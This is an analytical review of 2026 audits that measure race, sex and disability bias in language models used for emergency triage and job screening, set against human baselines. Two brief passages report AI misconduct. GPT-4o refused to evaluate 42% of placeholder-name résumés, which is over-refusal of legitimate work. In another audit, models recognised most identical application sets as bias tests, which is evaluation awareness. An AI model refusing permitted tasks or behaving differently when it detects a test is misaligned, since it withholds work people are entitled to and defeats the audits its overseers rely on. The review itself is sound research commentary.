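An audit of children's triage supports the idea that training on nurses' scores can override much of what a model learned earlier. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line of background to a case, such as the child's race, language or insurance, and checked whether the score changed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B changed its score 16% of the time. After training on more than 100,000 cases with nurses' scores, it changed its score only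 5% of the time. It still responded to medical facts, and moved every case to a more urgent level when the added line described a child having a seizure. The audit did not test whether the patient's sex affected the score. It also doesn't show that the nurses were unbiased, because the researchers don't list race or insurance among the fields in the training data, and a model can't learn how nurses react to details missing from its data.

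The rewriting could also distort the Bordeaux result, since a second model edited the notes. A real effect of sex should reverse when the swap is reversed, while a side effect of editing should push the score the same way in both swaps. When the researchers removed the sex field and changed only the notes, scores became more urgent in both swaps, by 10.3 points for men rewritten as women and 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. The part that reverses is half the difference between these figures, or 1 point, so nearly all of the change must be a side effect. The same calculation on the full records gives an effect of sex of about 1 point and a side effect of only a quarter of a point, so editing is unlikely to explain the main result.

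Unrecorded signs of illness are harder to rule out. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that their result can't be explained by men arriving sicker, since both versions of a record contain the same medical facts, but this holds only for facts in the record. If men tended to look worse than women with the same recorded symptoms, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of sex, as with the pale patient described earlier. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish what nurses do at the bedside, and recommend that clinicians re-score matched pairs of notes.

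### Models without training on nurses' scores

A hospital that buys a chatbot for triage may not train it on local records. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit that preceded their work on pain, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five such models with records from the same Boston hospital. Each case was a few lines long and gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medicines. The hospital's data contain no names, so the researchers added a first name that suited the patient's sex and race. They made a second version of 9,346 cases with the other sex and a matching name, and told each model to score both versions as an experienced triage nurse would.

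Young and Matthews report the share of pairs in which the female and male versions got different urgency scores (the flip rate). They also report the ratio of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent score to pairs in which the male version did. For Gemini 3 Flash, 11.7% of pairs flipped, with a ratio of 1.34 to 1. The female version therefore got the less urgent score in 6.7% of pairs and the male version in 5.0%, a gap of 1.7 points. In general, the gap is *f*(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), where *f* is the flip rate and *r* is the ratio. This gap is the same measure as the 1.1 points in Bordeaux and the 2.2 in Boston.

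| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Gap in points (range implied by the ratio's 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 (3.7 to 5.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 (1.0 to 2.4) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 (−0.1 to 1.2) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 (−1.3 to 0.2) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 (−3.0 to −0.4) |

The Boston estimate is the better human baseline because it comes from the same hospital and uses the same triage scale. DeepSeek's model shows roughly twice the bias of the Boston nurses, Gemini about the same, GPT-4.1 Nano less, and Nemotron a bias in the opposite direction. Mistral Small leans slightly towards women, but its gap could easily be zero. Because the five models differed this much on the same cases, it isn't safe to generalise that language models under-triage women.

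The Bordeaux bias is almost the same as Gemini's when both are calculated as ratios (Bordeaux's is about 1.3). Young and Matthews describe the bias they found as substantially larger than the one from Bordeaux, but they compare their ratio with a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The ratio for the Boston nurses is lower, about 1.2, even though their gap in percentage points is twice as large as Bordeaux's, because the model trained on their scores flipped far more often (28% of pairs).

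The match between Gemini and the nurses is still only approximate. Bordeaux is in a different country, and its triage scale depends more on how soon a doctor should see the patient. The Boston estimate avoids both differences, but its records include long discharge notes, which doctors write after triage, and it does not involve changing names. Young and Matthews also chose their cases to cover every level and complaint, so 17% were level 1, compared with 6% of the hospital's patients. In both cities, the human figure comes from a model that imitates nurses, which adds uncertainty.

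The bias was also stronger in some cases than the averages show. For chest pain, DeepSeek's model gave the woman the less urgent score in 91 pairs and the man in only 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8. This is worrying because studies of hospital records have found that women with acute heart disease already get less urgent scores than men.

Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.9 for patients under 45 to 2.1 for those 65 and over. Young and Matthews call this the opposite of the human pattern, since it is younger women who die in hospital after a heart attack much more often than men of the same age. The comparison is weak because deaths depend on much more than triage.

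A hospital could easily miss such a bias. One common check is whether women and men with the same score are equally ill. DeepSeek's model did as well on this check as any model in the audit. At every level, the shares of women and men later admitted to the hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A gap of 4 points in 100 cases has little effect on averages like these.

### What removing name, sex and age did

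One remedy is to hide the patient's traits from the model. Young and Matthews removed the name, sex and age from both versions of each case and ran the models again.

| Model | Flips when name and sex differ | Flips after removal | Agreement with nurses before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
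| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Young and Matthews conclude that removing the name, sex and age worked for some models and failed or backfired for others. A simpler reading is that the second column of figures measures noise, meaning how often a model changes its answer when the text stays the same. Without those details, both versions of a case should be identical, so sex can't cause any remaining flips. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeats. They took flip rates above 5% as evidence of sensitivity to gender in all five models. For DeepSeek's model and Mistral Small, the flip rate was about the same whether or not the patient's sex differed. Nemotron was so unstable that its flip rate is almost no evidence of whether sex affects its answers.

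The direction of the flips is better evidence, because noise can't explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15. After removal, the ratio was 1.00, as it should be when the texts are identical.

Removing these details also made all five models agree less with the nurses, perhaps because age matters medically. Young and Matthews therefore tried removing only the name and sex for two of the models. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they attribute this remaining bias to age. But this time they compared each stripped case with the original, which still stated the patient's name and sex, so the ratio may reflect bias in the originals. Two stripped versions of the same case would again be identical, with or without the age.

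Pairs of this kind can't test the main objection to hiding traits, which is that other details may reveal them. A real woman's record can differ from a man's in the medicines it lists or in how the nurse words a complaint, but both versions of a test case contain the same details. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) examined 32 such indirect signals, and Young and Matthews cite it as evidence that bias can remain after labels are removed.

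Guerra-Adames and colleagues got a more encouraging result with real groups of patients. Their model had scored women as less urgent than men by an average of 0.033 of a level. After they removed all mention of sex from the Boston records and retrained the model, the difference was 0.0005, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. Other details in these records evidently did not recreate the gap. A hospital that trains its own model could do the same, although the researchers have not tried it on the Bordeaux data.

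### The separate effects of name and sex

Young and Matthews also changed the stated sex and the name separately. With DeepSeek's model, changing only the sex gave a ratio of 1.57, or a gap of about 2.4 points. Swapping one name for another of the same sex and race had no consistent effect. Changing the sex and the name together gave the full 4.4-point gap. A matching name may strengthen the effect of the stated sex, or a mismatched name may weaken it, since changing only the sex produces patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

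For Gemini, changing only the sex gave a ratio of exactly 1.00. Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias arises only when sex and name change together, and that the two models work in opposite ways. But they ran Gemini's separate tests through a different online service from the main test. The flip rate in the separate tests was between 18% and 19% whether they changed the sex, changed the name or removed both, compared with 11.7% when they changed sex and name together. The switch of service could explain this pattern, so the contrast between the models needs to be retested with all of Gemini's tests on the same service.

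### Fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model to ignore the patient's traits did not reliably reduce bias. Such an instruction lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1 Nano's gap went from 0.5 points against women to about 4.2 points against men, and its flip rate rose from 10% to 38%.

Aljohani and colleagues told all their models to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details, yet two of the largest changed their score about 41% of the time when a line about the patient's background was added. One of these was a medical model, so neither size nor medical training guaranteed stable scores. Many of the changes probably happened because a line was added, regardless of what it said. Before its extra training, Qwen2.5-7B changed 16% of its scores when "White" was added and 19% when "Non-Hispanic Black" was added, with similar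 net shifts towards less urgent scores (1.7 and 2.0 points).

The models did worse when Young and Matthews told them to reason step by step, considering the complaint, the vital signs and the likely resources before choosing a level. Agreement with the nurses fell for all five models, from 0.54 to 0.36 for DeepSeek's and from 0.60 to almost zero for Gemini, which put 93% of patients at level 1. Flip rates rose to between 47% and 64% for the four models other than Gemini. Young and Matthews suggest that a model that lists risk factors one by one treats each as a reason for more urgency.

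That may be part of the explanation, but the reasoning prompt also left out the standard prompt's explanation that 1 is the most urgent level and 5 the least. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a long chain of reasoning could be cut off before the score. Yet they extracted a score from all but five of about 374,000 answers. If their software took a number from an unfinished answer, it could easily have picked up the "1" that labels the first step. Checking a sample of Gemini's level 1 answers would show whether this happened. Without that check, the result is a reason to test a reasoning prompt before using it in a hospital, but weak evidence that reasoning itself harms triage. Young and Matthews did not test models trained specifically to reason.

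## Identical job applications under different names

Researchers have been sending employers matched fictitious applications for decades, so the human figures for hiring come from employers themselves, unlike those in the triage studies, which came from models trained to imitate nurses.

### How employers respond to names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half had names that birth records showed to be distinctively White, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers tested the names on people in Chicago and dropped those, such as Maurice, that many didn't associate with the race shown in the records. Applicants with White names got one callback for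 about every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black names got one for about every 15. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés helped White applicants more, so the gap was wider among better-qualified candidates.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports on 83,643 applications sent to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Most jobs received eight applications, half of them under Black names. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 2.4). The gap varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the study found no sign that any firm favoured Black names.

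Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points. But some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms. Hoffman's trainees also leaned in opposite directions, which left their average near zero.

### Fourteen models asked for a yes or no

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had language models screen job applicants. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble the firms Kline and colleagues studied, and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The names came from the two field experiments. Each model saw one profile at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer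 "yes" for a phone interview or "no". To test for sex bias, the researchers also made 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman of the same race.

In the table, a positive gap favours White names or men, and the callback rate is the one from the race test.

| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (95% interval) | Sex gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
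| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| gpt-oss 120B | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.22) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | no result |
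| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |
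| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured White names. All 13 later models leaned towards Black names. Nine of those gaps are statistically significant, or seven after correcting for testing 14 models. Most are small, with a median of about 0.6 points, and only the smallest Llama model's gap is larger than the employers'.

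Gao and colleagues give the employers' gap as 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's is larger. The original study's main estimate for employers is 2.1 points, which is almost identical to GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. Gao and colleagues say their figure is adjusted for employer and occupation, but that should change it little, because nearly every job received as many applications with Black names as with White ones.

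The match depends on the measure, however, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for nearly every applicant. The rates for the two models below are calculated from rounded overall rates, so they could be off by half a point.

| | White names | Black names | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 9.7% | 6.5% | +3.2 | 1.5 |
| Large US employers | 25.1% | 23.0% | +2.1 | 1.1 |
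| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.1% | 89.9% | +2.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.5% | −3.0 | 0.9 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased against Black-named candidates than large employers were, as measured by the odds ratio. It rejected them about 27% more often than White-named candidates, while the employers rejected them only about 3% more often. Llama 3.1 8B's bias was about as strong as the large employers' but favoured Black names, since an odds ratio of 0.88 in favour of White names is the same as 1.13 in favour of Black names.

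Large employers showed no average gap between men and women, so the newer models had no human bias to reverse, though Gao and colleagues report the same reversal for sex as for race. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women. Most of these gaps are well within the range that Kline and colleagues found among individual firms. Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points is about two standard deviations from the average firm.

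### Why only the pairs that disagree matter

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Each of these pairs adds a callback to both groups or to neither, so the whole gap comes from the other 1,396 pairs. The model invited only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all 24,024.

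McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If names made no difference, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The 1,396 disagreements would split into about 698 each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 higher. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

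Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly explain this result. (Subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that pairs come in whole numbers.)

GPT-5.4-mini changed its answer in more pairs (1,775), but 871 of the changes favoured the White name and 904 favoured the Black name, so its statistic is only 0.6.

The test assumes the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each job posting. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole postings, which gave the intervals in the first table. Their main conclusions stayed the same. The large number of pairs makes the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo very precise, but the estimate does not show how other models from 2023 would have behaved.

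### How strong the case for a reversal is

There is good evidence that newer models no longer favour White names on this task, since none of the 13 tested, from eight companies, leans towards White names. The evidence that the bias reversed between generations is much weaker, because it includes only one older model.

Other results for models of that period are mixed. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found no racial or gender bias in a few models, though its résumés were less closely matched. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. GPT-3.5's preference for men in the yes-or-no test may therefore depend on the task.

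Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models towards minority names and then, as the techniques matured, towards neutrality. Their main evidence is OpenAI's sequence of models, whose gaps went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. However, GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. They also argue that the racial and gender gaps have a common cause, because models that favour Black names tend to favour women. In their published figures, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 with GPT-3.5-turbo and −0.07 without it, so this pattern also depends on one model. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested no base models.

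The task also differs from real screening. The models saw the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work. They had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 model. A model could say yes to every candidate, and callback rates ranged from 13% to 91%, compared with 24% among large employers. A firm with ten interview slots would have to rank candidates or set a stricter cut-off, which could change the gap.

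A more realistic test might also show more bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt led to gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as they did in most of the newer models here.

At least one row of the results needs checking. The overall callback rate of gpt-oss 120B was 13% in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although both tests used the same prompt and profiles built in the same way. This difference is 200 times as large as the model's race gap, and Gao and colleagues don't explain it.

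### Choosing one of two candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The test covered 70 professions. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so the men's and women's CVs were equally good overall.

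The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, 13.8 points more often than the man. All 22 models favoured women, and their combined decisions favoured women in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger in professions where more women work. Stating the candidate's sex on the CV as well as the name raised the woman's share to 58.9%.

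Rozado's significance test counts each decision twice, once as a choice of one sex and once as a rejection of the other. This makes the results look more certain than they are, and a few of the weaker results for individual models might not be significant if each decision were counted once. The overall preference is so large that it would still be significant.

The difference almost disappeared when the models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10. Women still scored slightly higher on average, but the effect was not significant for any single model. A model that rates two CVs about equally can give both an 8, but if it has to pick one, a faint preference for women's names is enough to break the tie. A company that uses a model to score applicants separately might therefore see almost no bias, but it would see a large one if it used the same model to choose between two finalists.

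The order of the CVs mattered even more than the candidates' sex. The models picked the first candidate in 63.5% of decisions, a gap of 27 points, which is about twice the gap between women and men. This did not cause the preference for women, because each pair was shown in both orders, so each sex came first equally often. In real use, nobody swaps the order and asks again. If a firm listed its applicants alphabetically, the models would favour people whose names come early in the alphabet, which could disadvantage some ethnic groups more than others.

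### Scores and salaries

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold about 11% of management positions. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names, with prompts written in Japanese. The overall score was 0.16 points higher for women on a ten-point scale. The difference was clear for four models but not significant for Llama 3.3. Women's higher scores appeared for finance managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses.

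The effect is in the same direction as in Rozado's results, and it is again small when models score candidates one at a time. No Japanese recruiters scored the résumés, so the study has no human baseline. It also provides little evidence about Japanese careers, because the employers, schools and achievements were still American.

Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and sex did not significantly reduce the difference. Removing the name eliminated it, but only because the two versions were then identical, as in the triage audit. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name.

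Keita and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when they asked about pay. They made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of sex and ethnic background. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

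The versions differed in how they described the applicant, not only in names. A résumé might describe a woman as "understanding" and a "people manager", but a man as "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 of the résumés and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the man a higher estimate in the role of ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

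GPT-4o mini gave women a callback rate 1.85 points higher than men's in Gao's test, but when acting as an ordinary recruiter in Keita's, it estimated salaries that averaged $899 more for men. The same model might therefore call back more women but offer them less. The salary question is partly a request for a prediction, and a model that has learned that men earn more may predict higher pay for a man without rating him the better candidate. If an employer based its offers on these estimates, women would still be paid less.

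### A mostly null result from newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the way a question is asked determines the bias found. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 397B, to rate an application, accept or reject it, and rank four applications.

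The 36 comparisons planned in advance covered three areas, three question formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each compared with White ones, and women compared with men). None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the callback rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, and the confidence interval excludes a gap of more than about 0.5 points in either direction.

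This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found a median gap slightly larger than that for later models. But the narrow interval comes from only 12 candidate profiles. Each racial group received 600 yes-or-no decisions across the five models, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. The names almost never changed an answer, probably because most profiles were clearly good enough or clearly not. Gao and colleagues tested models on thousands of different profiles and postings, which would include many more borderline cases.

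The ratings fit Gao's results better. On a five-point scale, candidates with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Neither difference was statistically significant after the correction, but both were in the same direction as the gaps in Gao's newer models. When two of the models reasoned before answering, their average difference in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This test was exploratory, but it suggests that audits that test models without reasoning may slightly overstate the bias of systems that use it.

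The null result is stronger for the hiring rankings than for lending and triage. An equivalence test shows that any penalty for Black names in the hiring rankings is smaller than the largest ranking penalty reported in the aid study, but the data can't exclude a penalty of that size for lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial biases to the triage rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It reliably detected the larger biases, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

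Their ranking test avoids a problem with many audits. When a model ranked four identical applications under names from four racial groups, it declared a tie every time. The models also tied every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the identical sets as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also used applications of varying quality and rotated the names among them. The models described only 2% of these sets as bias tests, and no race effect appeared in them either.

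Whether an audit used ratings or rankings made no detectable difference. The position of the application had a clearer effect, though a much smaller one than in Rozado's test. The first of four candidates gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this is about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings, but the difference is too uncertain to say that position matters more. Rozado's effects may be larger because the models had to choose between similar candidates, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and included clearly stronger and weaker applications.

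One of the researchers' checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. A fault in how the applications were assigned gave Black names to weaker candidates more often, so rewording the instructions seemed to produce a penalty of about 0.3 rating points for Black names. The effect vanished when the researchers compared the same applications.

### Names, dialect and stated race

All these audits rely mainly on names, and a model may not infer race from a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of signalling that a user is Black or White: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations with the model, and a direct statement. The study used 14.8 million prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or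 landlord was breaking the law, so it concerns advice to users rather than decisions about applicants.

The choice of signal often changed the direction of the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one signal showed a statistically significant advantage for Black users and another showed one for White users. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for sex. With so many prompts, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so both biases may have been small even where the direction changed.

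Names tended to produce the smallest differences. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 9% to 36% of users with distinctively Black first names as Black, depending on the list of names. It identified 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. A model that shows no gap between names may therefore treat the groups equally, or it may not have inferred race from the names. Gao and colleagues used last names as well as first names, which should make race easier to infer, but they did not check whether the models inferred it.

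Stronger signals create a different problem because they change more than the apparent race. Dialect, for example, alters the grammar and vocabulary of the whole request. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers, so the wording itself was probably the cause. Whatever the cause, a job applicant who writes in that dialect would be affected, and hiding the applicant's name would not prevent it.

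## Hiring preferences before and after post-training

Gao and colleagues attribute the change of sign between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models to post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of post-training directly by giving the same hiring choices to 9 base models and 20 post-trained ones, 10 of which have a matching base model in the study.

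### From job statistics to a forced choice

The choices covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, Wang and colleagues took the distributions of skills, education and work experience from a public database of US jobs and drew 100 candidates from them at random. GPT-4o turned each candidate's data into a job history without names or pronouns. Each résumé came in eight versions, headed by a form stating whether the candidate was male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. The form did not name the disability, so a model had no information on whether it mattered for the job.

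Each occupation had 400 comparisons. In each one, a model read the job requirements and two résumés in random order, then had to answer "1" or "2". A base model only continues text, so the number it wrote next counted as its decision. Wang and colleagues left out the base version of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it could not do the task reliably.

The two candidates differed in their qualifications as well as their traits, so no single choice reveals a bias. But the traits were random, and with 70,800 choices per model a regression can separate their effects:

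log (odds of choosing A over B) = sum of *β* × (A's trait − B's trait) + sum of *δ* × (A's qualification − B's qualification)

Each *β* is the effect of one trait when everything else is equal. For women it is 0.119 in the post-trained models, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by *e*^0.119, or 1.13. An extra year of education has a coefficient of 0.122. The ratio of the two coefficients shows that being a woman raises the odds as much as 0.97 more years of education, or about 12 months. By the same calculation, being Black has the same effect as about 8 more months of education, and having a disability has the same effect as 6 to 7 fewer months.

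These effects are modest. If two candidates differed only in sex, the post-trained models would choose the woman 53% of the time. The study found no significant interactions between the traits, so their effects roughly add up. A disabled Black woman would still have a slight advantage over a White man without a disability.

### Comparison with employers

The human figures come from a meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, which combined 361 correspondence experiments from several countries between 2005 and 2020. A ratio below 1 means the first group does worse.

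| | Employers: ratio of positive responses (95% interval) | Post-trained models: odds ratio | Effect on the human bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) | 1.13 | amplifies |
| Black compared with White candidates | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.73) | 1.08 | inverts |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.66) | 0.94 | reduces |

Employers' bias against disabled applicants is the largest of the human biases here. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses from employers, while the models' odds of choosing them were about 6% lower.

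US figures are less extreme but in the same direction. A meta-analysis of 28 US field experiments implies a ratio of 0.74 for Black applicants, and an experiment in which applicants disclosed a disability also gives 0.74. Wang and colleagues list 0.87 for the large employers that Kline and colleagues studied, although the published contact rates give 0.92. Compared with any of these figures, the models still reverse the racial bias and penalize disability less.

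The employers' figures are ratios of response rates, but Wang and colleagues compare them directly with odds ratios, which are a different measure. If employers answered 25% of White applicants, a response-rate ratio of 0.68 would correspond to an odds ratio of 0.61. Converting the employers' figures to odds ratios would therefore make employers look somewhat more biased, but it would not change any of the three conclusions.

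The difference in the task matters more. Employers in these experiments usually had to infer race from a name and could reply to as many applicants as they liked, whereas the models were given race on a form and had to pick one of two people. Rozado's test showed that a forced choice can magnify a preference for women. The amplified advantage for women is therefore the least secure of the three findings, especially since women's advantage with human employers is only 4% and Kline and colleagues found none on average.

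The average for disability also combines models that disagree. In an earlier version of the study, all 19 post-trained models favoured women and 17 favoured Black candidates. But some favoured disabled candidates and others disfavoured them, so a disabled applicant's prospects would depend on which model the employer used.

### Large percentages of small effects

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. The table shows these effects as gaps between two equally qualified candidates in a matched pair. A positive gap favours the group named in the row. The gaps and the months of education are calculated from the published coefficients.

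| | Gap in base models | Gap after post-training | Worth in education, base | Worth in education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.3 points | +6.3 points | 14 months | 16 months |
| Black candidates | +0.9 points | +4.8 points | 10 months | 12 months |
| Disabled candidates | −1.7 points | −4.4 points | −19 months | −11 months |

Post-training made all three effects much larger in percentage points. In months of education, however, it barely changed the advantages of women and Black candidates, and it nearly halved the disability penalty.

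The measures disagree because post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything. The weight on education rose by 352%, on work experience by 326%, and on grades by 249%. Base models chose almost at random. If a model judged the candidates in one decision out of four and chose at random in the others, every effect would appear at about a quarter of its true size. Training that only stopped the random choices would then quadruple every effect, including the biases.

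Against that standard, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than expected. They are about five times as large after post-training, while the weights on qualifications are 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The disability penalty is only 2.5 times as large, so it shrank relative to the weights on qualifications. *AI Alignment Amplifies* accurately describes what an applicant would experience, because employers use post-trained models and a 6-point gap loses an applicant more interviews than a 1-point gap. The title describes where the preferences come from less well, since most of the increase could come from models choosing more consistently.

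*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) fits this reading. It measured expertise scores for prompts about people of different groups and occupations. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order.

The percentages are also imprecise, because they come from dividing by effects close to zero. The 95% interval for the base models' preference for Black candidates runs from 0.010 to 0.027 in log odds. Dividing the increase by each end of that interval gives a range of about 280% to 770%. Two other statistical methods give estimates of 0.010 and 0.004 for the base preference, neither significant at the 5% level.

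### Could the prompt explain the difference?

A base model may not treat a prompt as a request for a decision. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did not score base models on survey questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* because those models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Wang's base models may have had a milder form of this problem. A regression on all the candidates' characteristics predicted the models' choices slightly worse than a constant guess. That can happen when models favour one position regardless of which candidate is in it, although Wang's study found no effect of order on average.

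This kind of failure adds noise without favoring any group. Because sex, race and disability were assigned at random, a model that always picks the first candidate picks about as many women as men. Poor prompting could therefore make base models look more neutral than they are and exaggerate the effect of post-training, but it could not easily turn a preference for White candidates into a preference for Black ones.

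Default settings also differed between models, and some of the post-trained models reason before they answer. Part of the change may come from that reasoning rather than from different preferences.

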